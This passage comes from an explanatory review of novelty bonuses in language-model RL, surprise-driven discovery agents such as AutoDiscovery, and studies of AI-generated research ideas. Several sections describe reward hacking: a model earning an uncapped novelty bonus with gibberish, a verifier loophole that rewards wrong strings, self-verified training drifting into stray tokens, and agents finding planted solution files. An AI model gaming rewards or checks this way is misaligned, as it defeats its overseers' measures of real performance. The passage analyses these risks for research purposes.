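Suppose that the model writes four answers to a problem. Two are correct, one by a common route and one by an unusual route, and the two wrong answers differ in the same way. For Dai and colleagues' formula, let B be 0.1 for the common answers and 0.3 for the unusual ones, with α and ω at 1. For the count-based method, let the bonuses be 0.1 and 0.5, with γ at 0.4. For the frozen-reference bonus, r is 1 or 0, and with only two correct answers z is −1 for the common one and 1 for the unusual one. The resulting advantages are:

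| Answer | No bonus | Capped improbability | Count-based | Frozen reference, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and common | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Correct and unusual | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Wrong and common | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Wrong and unusual | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.60 | −0.99 |

All three bonuses favour the correct, unusual answer and differ mainly in how they score the wrong, unusual one. The capped and count-based bonuses reduce the penalty for that answer, while the frozen-reference bonus treats both wrong answers alike.

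Penalizing unusual mistakes less can be useful because confident mistakes still receive the larger penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of training, their bonus lowers the probability of confident wrong answers more than that of hesitant ones. In their experiment with plain GRPO, the model at first gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training, so the model's confidence remained a better guide to whether it was right.

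### Why the bonus needs a limit

Suppose the wrong, unusual answer is gibberish, with B at 3. Without the cap, its reward would be −1 + 3 = 2, more than the 1.3 for the correct, unusual answer. With the cap, it is −0.67. Dai and colleagues warn that an uncapped bonus could reward improbable, low-quality text in this way, though they don't report an experiment without the cap.

This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that a model maximising the uncapped bonus would have to produce the noise itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that text generation has no randomness apart from the model's choice of tokens, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. Averaged over the answers a model might write, B is roughly the entropy of its choices, which is highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary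 of 150,000 tokens, a model choosing this way would write nonsense and earn a bonus of about 11.9.

A particular string of nonsense would stop earning the bonus as training made it more probable, much as a single picture on a television becomes familiar. Under a frozen reference, the string would stay improbable, so the frozen-reference bonus depends heavily on the correctness check. That check still leaves a small loophole because the puzzle verifier looks only at the final board. A model could add strange tokens to the reasoning behind a correct solution and earn a bonus of up to 0.2.

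Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these worries are realistic. When they left out the filter for code, repetition and rare characters, average accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of plain GRPO, and pass@k fell to 63.8%. Adding the bonus to individual tokens instead of whole answers also did worse than plain GRPO on both measures.

A large novelty bonus can hurt performance even when only correct answers earn it. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives correct answers a larger bonus the less they resemble other answers to the same problem, and also restarts from promising partial solutions. At the best bonus weight, average accuracy was 52.0% and pass@16 was 73.2%. At five times that weight, they fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, below the 47.1% and 66.4% of plain GRPO.

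### How much the bonuses helped

The table compares each bonus with the same training without it. The row for Hu and colleagues uses their novelty bonus alone.

| Bonus | Model | Test | Single-attempt accuracy | At least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024 only for the last column) | 48.2% → 50.6% | 41.9% → 48.5% (16 attempts) |
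| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Six mathematics benchmarks | 40.5% → 42.2% | 65.2% → 67.4% (8 to 256 attempts) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Spider database queries | 74.7% → 78.0% | 82.9% → 85.6% (16 attempts) |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | OLMo 3, 7 billion | OlymMATH-Hard | 2.8% → 3.2% | 29% → 36% (32 attempts) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Six mathematics benchmarks | 47.1% → 51.1% | 66.4% → 70.6% (16 attempts) |

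Every figure rose, but some of the gains come from only a few problems. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so Dai and colleagues' gain in the last column is about two problems. Zhang and colleagues' gain in pass@k on mathematics comes entirely from AIME, where their method solved four more problems out of 60. On the other four benchmarks together, pass@k fell slightly. Their gain in average accuracy is more convincing because it appeared on all six benchmarks. On Spider, the bonus recovered only 2.7 of the 11.7 points of pass@16 that plain GRPO had lost.

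The rise from 29% to 36% on OlymMATH-Hard is also uncertain. Of the 100 problems, 16 were solved only with the bonus and 9 only without it. If each of those 25 problems had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time. Accuracy also fell on some of the training puzzles, from 79.5% to 46.0% on one called Bridges, though it rose on two others. The bonus barely improved the success rate of single attempts at the hard mathematics problems, so it is mainly useful to someone who can generate many answers and check them.

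There is direct evidence that the bonuses made reasoning more varied. With the frozen-reference bonus, abandoned approaches returned to 0.41 per answer, and tentative ideas recovered from 0.6 to 1.2. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that this ability to change course explains the additional solutions. On the 16 problems solved only with the bonus, the patterns they linked to changing course appeared in 3 of 24 successful answers and 8 of 488 failed ones. The rate was much higher among the successful answers, but 21 of them didn't contain the patterns, so the patterns can't be the whole explanation.

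Hu and colleagues' full method also produced answers that overlapped less in wording and varied more in meaning. When they replaced their measure of novelty with the model's own surprise, pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 67.9%, and when they replaced it with a count of unfamiliar four-word sequences, it fell to 68.2%. An improbable sentence may express a familiar idea, so neither substitute is a good way to find a new solution.

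Several variants became unstable. When Dai and colleagues kept the weight ω constant, the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating, and average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Pass@16 was lower than without a bonus on all three benchmarks where they measured it. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

Entropy bonuses, a common alternative, reward a model for spreading probability over many possible next tokens, regardless of which one it picks. In pilot runs by Maniparambil and colleagues, an entropy bonus reached a pass@32 of 28% at its best, matching the novelty bonus, but its performance declined after step 5. Two other entropy methods collapsed, with best scores of 17% and 14%. These were single pilots with shorter answers and fewer puzzles, so they don't settle which approach is better. *On Advantage Estimates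 for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many other exploration methods for language models, including one based on random network distillation.

### Curiosity turned into caution

Novelty can also be a reason to distrust an answer. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. More answers mean more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a novelty term from the score:

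cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

This method works like random network distillation, except that it subtracts the prediction error from the reward instead of adding it, and the small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Unfamiliar answers lose the most reward, and the reward model is also more likely to be wrong about them.

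Suppose the reward model gives the four answers above scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 2.0, in the order of the table. The last answer, which is unusual and wrong, has the highest score and would be picked. If the prediction error is 0.2 for common answers and 1.5 for unusual ones, and λ is 1, the cautious scores are 0.8, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The common, correct answer now ranks first, and the unusual, correct answer ranks last. That ranking does no harm here, but it would if the unusual answer were the only correct one.

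Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the best N and at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

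Caution greatly reduced the damage from generating more answers. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which is stronger evidence that the reward model was weak than that familiarity is valuable. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the required format, which typical answers had.

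The network's prediction target also matters. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's features, with the same weighting, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. A useful warning therefore has to reflect what is unfamiliar to the reward model in particular.

The same signal can be a bonus during training on checkable problems and a penalty in best-of-N sampling. In training, a verifier checks each unusual answer, so the model can learn from both correct and incorrect ones. In best-of-N sampling, nothing corrects the reward model when it overrates an unusual answer, and the user receives that answer.

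### Tasks that no verifier can check

The successful novelty bonuses were all used on mathematics, puzzles or database queries, where a verifier could check the answers. Advice, essays and explanations of the news usually have no verifier, and none of these experiments tested whether a novelty bonus would improve them. Research agents that choose hypotheses for their novelty face a similar difficulty.

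A developer could replace the verifier with a reward model and give the bonus to answers it scores highly, but Yu and colleagues' results suggest that reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, which a novelty bonus encourages. Asking the model to judge its own work also has problems. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a model trained directly on its own verification of its stories began inserting tokens that weren't English. In one opening sentence, a few stray symbols replaced a word. This happened without a novelty bonus, and many measures of novelty would have scored those symbols highly.

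Even a verifier may check too little of an answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to convert six digits into a string of twelve, but the verifier checked only the last two, so a wrong string with the right ending got the same reward as a correct one. A novelty bonus reserved for "correct" answers would also go to that wrong string, and would be larger if the model had found an unusual way to cheat.

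## Open-ended research agents rewarded for surprise or novelty

Novelty bonuses can help a language model on problems that have a verifier, but an agent exploring a new dataset has no list of correct discoveries to check against. It also has to choose its own questions, and most possible questions are dull. Some researchers let a language model judge which questions are interesting, while others reward the agent for results that change a language model's beliefs.

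### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. The observer watches the outputs arrive and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The definition has two conditions:

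- **Novel:** for every t and every T after t, there is a later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnable:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T. The more outputs the observer has seen, the better they can predict any particular future one.

Television static isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned that each pixel is white half the time, every later frame is equally hard to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the other condition, because the channels seen so far don't help the observer predict the next one.

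Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended. It kept finding strategies that beat expert players, and the players improved by studying those strategies. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended only for about a month of training, after which its new skills began to level off.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A stream of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from the designs and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues also let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, and so what is interesting. The definition doesn't require truth, so an online forum for conspiracy theories could be open-ended if the theories kept getting stranger and knowing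 the old ones helped readers follow the new ones.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

A task can be new and learnable but still pointless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (*OMNI*, 2023) imagine an agent rewarded only for learning progress, which might keep rearranging silverware into slightly different positions and never move on to anything else. They argue that agents will exploit any hand-written formula for interestingness, and suggest asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because these models learn from text in which people write about what they find interesting or boring.

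The software first weights each task by how fast the agent's success rate is changing. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model then predicts which others people would find interesting. If it labels a task boring, the software multiplies that task's weight by 0.001. So if the agent is improving ten times as fast on a boring task as on an interesting one, it still practices the boring task only a hundredth as much.

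Zhang and colleagues ran one test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 impossible ones. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the software chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
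|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and the language model's judgement | 14 | 82 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood can collect four. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced the language model with a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting.

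But "perfect" here means agreeing with the researchers, who had decided in advance that repeats were boring. Language models can evidently recognise near-repeats in a game, but scientific questions are harder to judge, and the model's opinion is still a proxy that an agent could learn to exploit. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) is a later version in which a language model also writes new tasks as code. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive before deciding whether it is interesting. This helps catch repeats, but it can't show whether a new task is worth learning.

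### How AutoDiscovery uses surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, object that even scientists disagree about what is interesting, so a model's imitation of their judgement is unlikely to be reliable. Their system instead looks for results that change a language model's mind. It gets a dataset and a description of it, but no research question, and repeats these steps:

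1. A language model proposes an experiment, meaning a new analysis of the dataset, and a hypothesis about the result.
2. The software asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. Other copies of the model write the code, run it, interpret the output and review the work. They get up to six attempts to make the code run.
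4. The software shows the model the results and asks another 30 times.
5. It compares the beliefs before and after, and decides whether the result was a surprise.
6. It uses the surprises so far to choose which earlier hypothesis to follow up next.

The software turns the answers into a belief using a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. Before the experiment, the belief is Beta(1 + number of "true" answers, 1 + number of "false" answers). After the experiment, the software adds the counts from the second set of answers to those from the first. The average of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b).

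Suppose the hypothesis is that older fish in a lake are heavier, and the model outputs "true" 24 times out of 30. Its belief is Beta(25, 7), with an average of 0.78. The analysis then finds no such relation, and the model outputs "true" only 3 times out of 30. The new belief is Beta(25 + 3, 7 + 27) = Beta(28, 34), with an average of 0.45. The Bayesian surprise is about 10.9 bits, and the software counts the result as a surprise because the average has also crossed 0.5. If the model had output "true" 9 times after the analysis, the average would have fallen only to 0.55 and the result wouldn't have counted.

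The 10.9 bits are hard to interpret because the Beta version treats 30 answers from one model as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If we treated the belief as a single probability, as in the tap-water example, its fall from 0.78 to 0.45 would give a Bayesian surprise of only 0.37 bits. Asking 60 times and getting the same proportions would roughly double the 10.9 bits. This didn't affect the original search, which gave each hypothesis a reward of 1 if the average crossed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced that reward with a continuous one based on the change in the average.

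The hypotheses form a tree, in which each branch follows up on earlier results. To decide where to go next, the software gives each hypothesis a score:

score = surprises in its branch / visits to its branch + C × √(2 × log(visits to its parent) / visits to its branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the software has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has 12 visits. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10, while one with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the software tries the second branch next.

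### Surprising to the model and to people

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, allowing up to 500 hypotheses per run. With the language model GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, it did no better than a simple search that always followed up the most successful branch.

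These counts measure how well the search finds surprises, but not whether the surprises are worth finding. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues had three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject evaluate each hypothesis. About 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises also surprised these evaluators. When the researchers instead rewarded the search for hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, only 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively, surprised them. Comparing the model's beliefs before and after an experiment predicted human surprise better than asking the model for its opinion.

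However, these people weren't necessarily experts on the datasets, and those with low, medium and high familiarity were surprised about equally often. They typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, answering four questions about each. They said how strongly they believed a hypothesis and whether it was interesting or useful, but not whether the analysis was sound, and a false result can surprise people because it contradicts something they correctly believe.

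These people also rated AutoDiscovery's findings as no more useful than those from the three alternatives. The average usefulness score was 0.79 with Bayesian surprise as the reward and between 0.78 and 0.80 with the alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that usefulness and interestingness are too subjective to guide a search. That may be right, but the ratings are equally consistent with surprise having no relation to usefulness.

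### How many surprises could be mistakes

Two annotators from the research team checked 175 experiments on one of the 21 datasets. They judged 98.6% valid, meaning that the data allowed the experiment and it could help test the hypothesis. They judged that the software had carried out 98.0% faithfully. The paper's appendix says the annotators saw the plan, the analysis and a summary of the automatic review. It doesn't list the code among these materials, and a mistake in code can be hard to spot from a summary written by the software that made the mistake.

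Even if these figures are right, errors may be much more common among the surprises. At most 3.4% of experiments failed one of the two checks, which would be 17 in a run of 500. Suppose that run produces 100 surprises. About 3 of them are mistakes if flawed experiments produce surprises as often as sound ones, and 17 are mistakes if every flawed experiment produces a surprise. The true figure is probably in between, because bugs often produce unexpected results.

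Chance patterns also produce false surprises, and the annotators' checks don't cover them. If the software tests 200 nonexistent relations at the usual 5% significance level, about 10 will appear real. AutoDiscovery's instructions encourage it to look at subsets of the data and combine columns into new variables, which creates more opportunities for false positives. It tests each hypothesis on the dataset it is exploring and doesn't confirm the result on a fresh sample.

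In most of the surprises, the model had instead predicted a relation that the analysis didn't support. Some of those relations may be real but too weak to show up in a small dataset. One example regression in Agarwal and colleagues' paper has 80 observations, and at that sample size a real correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance more than half the time. If the model treats such a failure as evidence that there is no relation, the result will count as a surprise, but the model's new belief will be wrong.

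The repeated questions also add some noise. If the model is equally likely to answer "true" or "false" both before and after the experiment, then with 30 answers each time, the average will count as crossing 0.5 about 35% of the time by chance. A model that answers "true" nine times out of ten would almost never cross by chance, so the noise affects only hypotheses on which the model is close to evenly split. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how many of these hypotheses there were.

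Finally, a result can be real but surprise the model only because of gaps in the model's knowledge. About a third of the surprises in the human study didn't surprise people, which is a rough indication of how common this is. We can't add this third to the other sources of error to get a total, because the categories overlap and nobody has measured the share due to chance. An independent team could get a better estimate by retesting a random sample of the surprising results on new data.

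### Letting beliefs change during the search

The original system doesn't take its earlier discoveries into account when it measures the model's belief in a new hypothesis. If it finds that older fish aren't heavier, it can count the same finding in male fish as a new surprise, and then again in fish from the northern half of the lake. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, June 2026) addressed this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier results before measuring its belief. It counted a result as a surprise if the result moved the model's average belief by at least 0.3, which also makes accidental surprises less likely.

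In runs of 200 hypotheses, taking earlier results into account removed more than half of the original surprises but also created some new ones. The net effect was a 37% drop, from about 85 surprises to 53. The researchers call the lost surprises spurious, meaning that the model could have predicted them from its earlier findings, not that they were false. Specialists in neuroscience and social science partly agreed, judging that earlier discoveries had largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

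Rewarding the search only for the remaining surprises did not change how many it found, so Agarwal and colleagues changed how it picks the next hypothesis. The new search discards near-duplicates and any hypothesis on which earlier results have moved the model's belief by more than 0.2. It then picks the remaining hypothesis least like those it has tested. In runs of 500 hypotheses on each of five datasets, it found about 31% more surprises, or 41 more per run. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the increase.

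The study counts changes in the beliefs of one language model, GPT-5-mini, which also helps choose what to test. It doesn't measure truth or usefulness. A 31% increase in surprises means the search wastes less of its budget on repetition, which is an improvement, but the additional surprises could be false or trivial as often as the old ones.

The new search may also make some errors harder to find. Suppose a bug makes it look as if older fish aren't heavier. That result changes the model's beliefs about closely related hypotheses, so the search discards them, although testing one might have exposed the bug. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when the evidence conflicts.

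### Novel ideas before and after the work

AutoDiscovery tests a hypothesis about a dataset in about 75 seconds. Most research ideas take far longer to test, so people often have to judge them before testing them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Software rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which ones the system had written.

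The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the researchers' averaged 4.84. The difference remained when the team compared ideas or reviewers instead of individual reviews. The model's ideas also scored slightly lower for feasibility, though this could easily be due to chance. Reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility, so rewarding an agent for high overall scores would do little to make its ideas more practical.

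The comparison was somewhat unfair to the researchers, most of whom came up with their idea on the spot and rated it as about average for them. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best and worst, compared with 50% for guessing. The best language model judge did slightly worse, at 53%. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites other work in which reviews written by language models paid too little attention to novelty compared with expert reviews.

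An idea can also be novel to a reviewer even when the system that wrote it has produced many similar ones. Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were clearly different. Each reviewer saw just a few, so their scores couldn't reflect the repetition.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts'. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details but not the main method. New reviewers then scored the results, again without knowing who had written each idea.

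| Average score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. They also ended lower than the scores of the experts' ideas, but with only 43 projects those differences aren't statistically significant. The study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's proposals, but weak evidence that the experts' ideas were better. Both studies used a model from 2024, and newer models may write ideas whose scores fall less.

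The fall in novelty is the most puzzling result, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less novel. Reviewers reading a finished paper may more easily recognise a familiar method, or may let disappointing results lower their other scores. In either case, the first novelty rating partly reflected how new the proposal sounded.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

An agent can produce thousands of proposals with less effort than it takes to test one, so testing becomes the bottleneck, and rewarding the agent for novelty can leave people with a growing pile of untested ideas. The system built by Si and colleagues wrote about 200 distinct ideas on each topic. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas, each took an average of 103 hours. At that rate, one topic's ideas would take about 20,600 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

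A longer list of ideas isn't necessarily worse if its best ideas are better, but scientists need a way to identify them. Si and colleagues' results suggest that ratings of novelty and excitement are a poor way to identify them. AutoDiscovery avoids part of the problem by testing each hypothesis itself, but scientists still have to confirm the surprising results on new data.

### Agents that ignore what they find

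Agents can also have too little curiosity. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would come across them while working on a task. In command-line tasks, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email through simulated apps, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

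| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | over 90% | under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents suspected a trap or thought that using the solution was cheating. They had a language model read what two of the agents wrote in the three steps after each sighting. The model found no case of suspicion, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in fewer than 5% of cases. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and carried on. Renaming the file made little difference.

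The agents could use the solutions when something drew their attention to them. One model, gpt-oss-120b, used the file in 37% of command-line runs. This rose to 53% when a message asked it, just after it had seen the file, whether anything it had observed was relevant, and to 95% when its instructions told it to run the file. AutoDiscovery similarly asks the model after every experiment whether it still believes the hypothesis. Without such a prompt, an agent may see an unexpected result and continue with its plan.

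A model that takes a result into account may give it too much weight. In one of AutoDiscovery's checks, GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan started at 0.96. After Agarwal and colleagues showed the model 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had known nothing about health beforehand. AutoDiscovery therefore adds together the model's answers from before and after it sees the facts, instead of using only the later ones. In this case, that kept the belief at 0.74.

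Engländer and colleagues found that agents used the planted solutions more often when they had more time to reason and fewer specialised tools. How often they used them also depended on training. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them on the first attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a wider range of tasks. But over ten attempts per task, the more broadly trained model used the planted solution at least once on 41.5% of tasks, compared with 26.9% for the AppWorld-trained model. The broadly trained model also solved slightly more tasks when it had ten attempts. Similarly, training on correct answers can narrow the approaches a model tries.

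Noticing more also helped on ordinary command-line tasks, which had no planted solution. An instruction to investigate every file before proceeding raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 40.0% to 44.5%. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways to train this habit, including examples in which files disappeared and came back halfway through a task, but none made the agents more likely to use what they found.
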